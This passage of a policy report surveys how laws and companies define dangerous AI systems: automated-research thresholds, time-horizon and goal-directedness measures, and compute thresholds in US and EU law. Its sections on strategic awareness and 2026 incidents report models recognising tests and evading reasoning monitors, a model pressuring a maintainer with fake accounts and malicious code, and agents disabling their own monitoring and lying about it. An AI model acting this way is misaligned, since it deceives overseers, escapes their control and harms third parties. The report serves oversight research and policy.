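An agent that can run a month-long engineering project has one of the nine abilities. To bring it under one of the four risks, someone would have to explain how its planning could lead to loss of control or another of the named harms. This requirement excludes many useful agents, but it calls for a forecast, because loss of control is an outcome rather than an ability, and its likelihood depends on the system's propensities and the safeguards around it. European law mainly uses training compute to decide which models count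 as posing systemic risk, so the four risks do more to limit what a company must look for than to limit which companies have duties.

### When AI does the AI research

The ability to automate AI research is the hardest to turn into a threshold. It threatens nobody directly, but Anthropic warns that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. Governments and companies would then have less time to prepare for them.

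Anthropic's policy allows two ways to cross this threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to research.
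- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to effort.

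Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to show that it was below the threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from that month and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusions about automated research. One weakness was the sample size and framing of a survey on the use of Anthropic's models.

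Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer captured improvements. The company's public report that month described a significant speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

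METR then investigated for eleven weeks, from August to October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

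| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster did Anthropic's scores rise? | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| What if METR analysed the data in other ways? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if it included other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

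The evidence for the two conditions differs in quality. The rise in scores is a measurement, though it depends on the choice of tests and is weaker evidence about messier work. The figure of 80% is a tentative judgement, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

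A regulator who saw only released models would have even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. To apply this criterion, a regulator would need access to a company's unreleased models and research records.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about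 a single model.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the line, although it agreed with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low. Automated research is therefore a poor criterion for a class of AI systems, since a company can meet it without anyone being able to say which of its models belongs to the class. It works better as a trigger for duties on the company, such as the alignment tests, externally reviewed reports and comprehensive logs of AI development that Anthropic's policy promises.

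OpenAI's version has drawn similar complaints. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company does not define "superhuman research-scientist". The essay also points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking abilities but not for self-improvement.

### How far to trust the tests

Lists of abilities are easier to use than most alternatives. Testers can check whether a model finds flaws in software, but they have no comparable test for Property X. A regulator could also revise the item on biological weapons without reopening the one on hacking.

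A positive result, such as a model breaking into a well-defended test network, is strong evidence of an ability. A negative result is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the test may not have brought it out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A model might also recognise a test and hide an ability, which better technique alone would not reveal.

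A list also covers only the abilities its writers thought of. Anderljung and colleagues wanted special rules partly because abilities can arise unexpectedly, and they considered it nearly impossible to test a model on every task it might do well. Companies can add items to their lists. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to study whether models could conceal their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent shutdown. A regulator could also add items, but it would need the power to investigate an ability before the list included it.

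Finally, a company that writes its own threshold also decides whether its models have crossed it, and has a commercial interest in the answer. GovAI reports that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on company frameworks. Wording such as "significantly help" may be good enough for a company's internal debate, but in a statute, two developers with equally capable models could read it differently, which would put the more cautious one at a disadvantage.

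## Can the traits be measured, and do the AI systems of 2026 have them?

In 2023, Matteucci and colleagues conceded that nobody could measure Property X directly. Since then, researchers have developed a widely used measure of the tasks that AI agents can finish and several experimental measures of goal-directedness. They still assess strategic awareness mostly from transcripts in which a model happened to reason about its own situation.

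### Planning and the time horizon

Researchers can sometimes see a simple plan inside a model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, often chose the rhyme word before it wrote the line. To judge planning on long tasks, testers give an agent jobs that a person could hardly finish without planning, and see how long the jobs can get before it fails. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a measure called the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

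METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. For most tasks, METR calculates the length by averaging the times of the successful attempts. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In an invented example, the curve gives 90% for ten-minute tasks, 50% for two-hour tasks and 23% for eight-hour tasks. The agent's time horizon is two hours, although it sometimes completes eight-hour tasks.

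Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the 2025 paper, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, her article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

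| System | Date of result | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on the harder tasks |

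The later version of the paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR leaves out jobs that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex program in which each repair reveals another fault. To finish it, an agent has to pursue one aim through many steps and change course when a step fails. Finishing such tasks is strong evidence of agentic planning, at least on tasks of this kind.

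The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and sometimes had to guess how long they would take a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, the true value for a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

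Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A law that applied above a fixed number of hours would have all these problems, and two competent testers could disagree about whether it covered the same agent.

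The tasks also favour work whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily reward a correct result. Models did worse on some work in METR's November tests that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent may therefore plan well towards a clear target but be poor at choosing which targets are worth pursuing.

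### Autonomy in tests and at work

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. People often read it as the length of time an agent can work alone, which METR says is a mistake. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

Conversely, an agent can have a great deal of autonomy while doing only short tasks. The firm with the late-paying customers could let its agent send reminders for six months without approving any of them, though each reminder might be a five-minute task. Autonomy depends on what the owner permits as well as on the model's skill. METR's tests can't measure that permission because METR grants it in advance, letting the agent work alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text.

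A more direct measure would be how much real work people can hand over without stepping in. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this is far less than the benchmarks suggest, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, he estimates that the benchmark trend gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the benchmark figure for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

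Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index rather than taking it from METR's measurements, so the ratios are rough. Critics have objected that the index may be a poor choice and that Anthropic's models may be further ahead. But the direction of the gap fits METR's findings. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. An experienced employee who knows the project could finish the same work sooner.

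The agents of 2026 can therefore run for a long time without approval and finish some long tasks that way. It is much less clear how often they succeed in ordinary workplaces.

### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

A time horizon does not show what an agent would pursue if nobody had given it a task. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing a goal to something if doing so helps them predict its behaviour, and measures how much it helps.

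In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about mice would give each direction a probability of 50%. They could predict better by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and so giving 80% to the direction of the cheese and 20% to the other.

The score compares the two predictions using natural logarithms, which penalise a prediction heavily when it gave a low probability to what happened:

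- Assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Assuming random movement: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

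Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence of a goal. Ten independent choices, all towards the cheese, would give a score of 6.9. An inspector therefore could not conclude that one agent was more goal-directed than another just because it scored higher on a longer task.

A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect. This is sensible for a mouse in a cage with no cheese, but it limits what a safety test can show. If testers seal an agent inside a computer where nothing it does could bring it more power, it will score 0 for seeking power, no matter what it would do outside. To get a useful score, testers would have to give the agent a real or fake opportunity to gain power, which has the drawbacks that Cohen described.

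*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections is that an observer can describe a goal in many ways. A mouse walking down a corridor may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its walk fits all three. Another is that calculating a score becomes unmanageable when several agents respond to one another. If a second mouse is after the same cheese, the first may walk away from it as a bluff. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

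Their argument is convincing against a single score for a model's general goal-directedness, but weaker against a narrower test, in which an inspector names a goal beforehand and checks whether it predicts the agent's actions. The inspector would still have to rule out other explanations. The debt-collecting agent, for example, might keep itself running because it wants to stay on, or because its owner told it to work until December.

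### Do models use the skills they have?

The mouse's score mixes motivation with skill, since a mouse with a poor sense of smell would also score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of skills − random result)

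Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and the model would average 18 if it fully used its skill at measuring blocks. If its towers average 17 centimetres, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with three to five simulated blocks. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error. To estimate how well a model could do on the whole task, the researchers tested it on each part separately and then ran a simulation.

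No model used its skills fully on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but models still didn't use their skills fully.

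The models kept roughly the same order across the four main tasks. This suggests that a model's goal-directedness may carry over from one setting to another, as a class of intrinsically dangerous systems requires. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models' only scaffold was a simple interface. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the environment's replies. The results are too old to indicate how diligent an agent of late 2026 would be.

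A high score is also not a sign of danger by itself, since a customer wants an agent that measures the blocks properly. Everitt and colleagues are concerned about excessive goal-directedness, where a system will use any means to reach its goal. They note that ethical behaviour often requires restraint. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. They tested only the goals they had set in the prompt. A model with a hidden goal could score high by working hard on the assigned task, or low because the hidden goal took priority.

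*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such tests with probes of the model's internal states. The tests change the environment and include tasks with several goals, to see whether the goal-directed behaviour persists. This approach could reveal a mismatch between an agent's behaviour and its internal representations, though Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of how to describe a goal applies to probes too.

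*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the behaviour that worries Carlsmith. It evaluated 22 models and reports that in agent tasks models showed "goal fixation" and ignored commands from people trying to intervene. It also reports that power-seeking grew non-linearly with autonomy. These findings concern propensity, which most capability tests miss. However, researchers designed the scenarios to expose such behaviour, so the findings do not show how often it occurs in normal use. An agent may also ignore a command during a task without having any aim that outlasts the task.

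### What models understand about their own situation

Any leading model can write a competent essay on what an AI system could gain from more computing power or from resisting shutdown. The hard part of judging strategic awareness is finding out whether the model uses that knowledge in its own plans.

Recognising a test is a limited sign of such understanding, because it requires no grasp of power. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Cohen's warning about systems that recognise tests therefore applies to models already in use, and good results on any other measurement are harder to trust.

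*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes something closer to strategic awareness. While reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, Højmark and Newman noticed that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in future. They had not prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

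This reasoning requires a model of how training works and of the AI system's own place in it. It also relates to a sub-goal on Bostrom's list, protecting present goals from change. A system with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training so that it keeps those goals and can pursue them after release. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the system seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted.

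Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour developed during reinforcement learning, from elaborate reasoning about how to obtain rewards. If so, it may not have come from a wish to preserve goals. They call it occasional, so the examples show that a current model can reason this way, not that it usually does. They want outsiders to study models throughout training, because a test of the finished model could come too late.

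OpenAI reports that one of its internal models, like GLM-5.3, sometimes considered during reinforcement learning how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or added warnings with training in mind. In others it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Because the same kind of reasoning led to different actions, it is hard to infer one settled purpose from the transcripts.

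### The incidents of 2026

Some of the best evidence of what agents will do comes from cases where they affected the outside world. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

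The institute then reran the scenario under different conditions. The model attacked no less often when testers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. GPT-4o had given a similarly good answer to Thorstad's question about curing cancer, but the institute's result shows that such answers may reveal little about how a model acts in the middle of a task.

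Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs also more often identified it as a test. The improvement may therefore be partly real and partly a result of the models treating the scenario as a test.

By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents involving its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

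On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

The incidents are strong evidence that agents of 2026 can attack real software, deceive people and interfere with the systems that monitor them. The agents also show a propensity to do so in at least some circumstances. But the 19 published cases do not show how often agents do this, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out or how many cases the company missed.

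Tests that replay one scenario many times are weak evidence that an agent has settled goals. An agent with a lasting desire for power should act on it in unrelated tasks, including ones where power would not help it do its job, and replaying one scenario can't show whether it does. An agent that weakens its monitoring may only be removing an obstacle to its current task.

That explanation is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a lasting desire for power. The debt-collecting agent had no such desire and still had a reason to avoid shutdown. If an agent disables a monitor to finish an ordinary task, the argument's prediction has come true on a small scale, even if it forgets the task an hour later.

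### Rating a leading agent

The following ratings are this report's own. They apply to an agent built from a leading public model of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and a scaffold with a browser and a command line. The evidence comes from several companies' models, so a rating of any one product would be less certain.

| Test | Rating | Main evidence | Where the evidence runs out |
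|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability (APS) | Probably met | AI proofs of famous open problems; OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra | Few comparisons with the best humans at tasks that bring power |
| Agentic planning (APS) | Met on clear tasks | Time horizons of up to 27 hours; recovery from mistakes | Messy projects and work that depends on judgement |
| Strategic awareness (APS) | Partly met | Reasoning about training; interference with monitoring; pressure on a software maintainer | How often, and how well, agents use such knowledge in plans |
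| Property X | High | Planning across many domains, with some understanding of people and of its own situation | No agreed scale, and little evidence of lasting goals |

Advanced capability requires skill at tasks that confer significant power, and mathematics alone may not count as one. Carlsmith's clause also requires a comparison with the best humans, but most of METR's human testers are merely skilled professionals. Hacking is stronger evidence of advanced capability, but OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, so an ordinary customer's agent might lack the trait even if the unrestricted model has it. Companies have also published little evidence on whether agents can run a whole hacking campaign.

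The rating for planning is the most certain. Anyone predicting how an agent would repair a large program would do badly without assuming that it was working towards a repair, which is all Carlsmith's definition requires. The rating applies to the agent, and the same model would not qualify just by writing a letter on request.

Strategic awareness is the hardest clause to judge. The model made fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, which suggests that it represented the maintainer's power to reject its code and looked for a way to influence them. This is a small, local plan about power over people. But the model might also have learned the tactic from text about hackers, without any broader understanding, and no test yet distinguishes these explanations.

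A leading agent of 2026 rates "high" on Property X by the published reasoning of Matteucci and colleagues. They rated Gato "high" because it planned and showed awareness within many domains, and the 2026 agent does this far better. If Gato's rating was too generous, CICERO's "medium" is a better comparison. CICERO negotiated only in a board game, while a 2026 agent can deal with real people in several kinds of work, so its lowest reasonable rating would be "medium to high". The agent is also high on capability, the other axis of their chart, which puts it in or near the chart's dangerous corner.

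### Do these agents belong in the class?

The best argument that the AI systems of 2026 have the traits is that Carlsmith's definition requires neither settled goals nor proof of what goes on inside a system. Leading agents plan, can probably outperform experts at some important tasks, and have sometimes acted against the people supervising them. The purpose of the class was to identify such systems before they could do great damage, so lawmakers who waited for proof of a settled desire for power might act too late. Companies also have stronger models they have not released. Much of the best evidence about those models is secret, though METR says much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's research was open to several interpretations anyway.

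One reply is that the agents' goals are too shallow. An agent takes its goal from a prompt and drops it when the task ends, and the same model may condemn an attack in one conversation and carry it out in another. Such an agent resembles Grace's household robot more than a strict maximiser. It may do harm through carelessness or persistence, but it has no goal of its own that would lead it to save resources or coordinate with other copies. The measures of goal-directedness do not contradict this view, because most of them test goals that researchers supplied.

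The reply becomes weaker as tasks get longer. An aim that disappears after an hour leaves little time to gain power, but an owner could give an agent a goal for a year. A scaffold can then supply some of the stability that the model lacks, by keeping notes that preserve the goal between sessions.

Another reply is that agents that fail most freelance projects, or need help after a few minutes of ordinary research work, are too weak to overcome human resistance. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. These are good reasons to doubt that today's agents could cause a catastrophe by themselves. But an agent can belong to the class without being able to take over anything, because Carlsmith set the capability threshold low enough to include systems that pose little threat.

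Under Carlsmith's definition, the leading agents satisfy the planning clause and probably the capability clause, so whether they belong to the class depends mainly on whether they have strategic awareness. Testers could learn more by giving one model many unrelated long tasks, each with a believable but unnecessary chance to gain access, money or freedom from monitoring. If the model took these chances even when they didn't help with the task, that would be much stronger evidence of a settled goal than any of the 2026 incidents. If it took them only when they helped, its behavior would still fit the argument from instrumental convergence, and its owners would have to worry most about the tasks they gave it.

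## Why do most laws use training compute, and how well does it work?

Most lawmakers have chosen to identify the most powerful models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, because an auditor could check it. A test that takes specialists months to run, and whose results they may interpret differently, is a poor basis for a legal duty. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that use training compute in this way, and a draft federal bill in the United States does the same.

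Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is like the car's speed.

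### Why lawmakers like compute

Pistillo and colleagues give six reasons for using training compute in law. More of it generally produces a more capable model, though with occasional surprises. No developer can train a model without it. It is a number, so applying it requires no judgement. Developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Finally, large amounts cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

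Timing is probably the most important of these reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a legal analysis from late 2024, explains that nobody can usually measure what a model can do until its developer has trained it. A rule about the training itself, such as a duty to protect an unfinished model from theft, has to be based on something the developer knows beforehand. The number of parameters and the amount of training data are also known beforehand and are just as objective as compute, but compute correlates more closely with performance and is harder to manipulate.

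A compute threshold meets two of Schuett's requirements for a legal definition, since it is precise and takes little effort to apply. It does less well on the others. If the number of operations is a poor guide to danger, the threshold will cover systems that are not dangerous or miss some that are, and it is flexible only if somebody has the power to change it.

### Estimating the total

For an ordinary language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

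training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. When the model predicts a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

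Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion parameters and will train it on 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ = 1.002 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is just over the American threshold. With 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.96 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, but nobody would expect one model to be more dangerous than the other.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count when estimating training compute. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, the same training data would require about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

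An inspector with access to the company's records could check the figure against its hardware. For example, a hypothetical company with 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If it had run the chips for four months, it could hardly argue that it had stayed below that threshold.

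Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate. When the research group Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate. It identified candidates partly by checking whether their test scores matched those of models known to be above the threshold. This reverses the reasoning behind the laws, which use compute to predict ability. A regulator that relied on such estimates would lose much of the benefit of a measure that doesn't depend on test scores, so it needs the power to see company records.

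The total can also grow after the main training run. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's current law in a database of AI legislation, the count includes later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning. A developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the main run and 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would reach 1.05 × 10²⁶ and exceed the law's threshold. A company can also have duties before it reaches the threshold, because the law covers anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough compute.

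### From the 2023 order to the state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The broad one resembled the definition of frontier AI that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that year. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model qualified even if safeguards stopped users from reaching these abilities.

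A company could not apply that definition by calculation alone, so the order also set temporary compute thresholds for its reporting duties. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so no developer had yet reached the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

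California's SB 1047 adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and its drafts first widened the class and then narrowed it. The version that the state senate passed in May also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model above the threshold, which would have caught efficient models in later years. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that provision with a cost test, so that a model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test changed nothing at first, because that much compute already cost more than $100 million. But as computing became cheaper, models above 10²⁶ would have begun to drop out of the class.

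Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test too, and it covered models derived from larger ones through distillation. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the amended New York law.

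| Measure | Compute threshold | Other ways into or out of the class | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department could set other conditions | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | 10²⁶ | In: models likely to match a 2024 model above the line | Later drafts replaced it |
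| SB 1047, final version | 10²⁶, or 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a covered model | Out: models costing $100 million or less to train, or $10 million or less to fine-tune | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | In: designation by the European Commission. Out: rebuttal by the developer | Law since 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | In force since January 2026 |
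| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | None | Discussion draft |

The state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues. The federal proposal, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dates from June. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. If passed as written, it would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models.

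The American state laws use the number of operations alone to decide whether a model is a frontier model, but the EU also considers other evidence. It classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, but its developer can rebut this by demonstrating that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. To do so, it considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

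Three states use the same threshold of 10²⁶, so developers need only one calculation for all three. This agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, because the later laws largely copied the earlier ones. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the number.

### From operations to ability to danger

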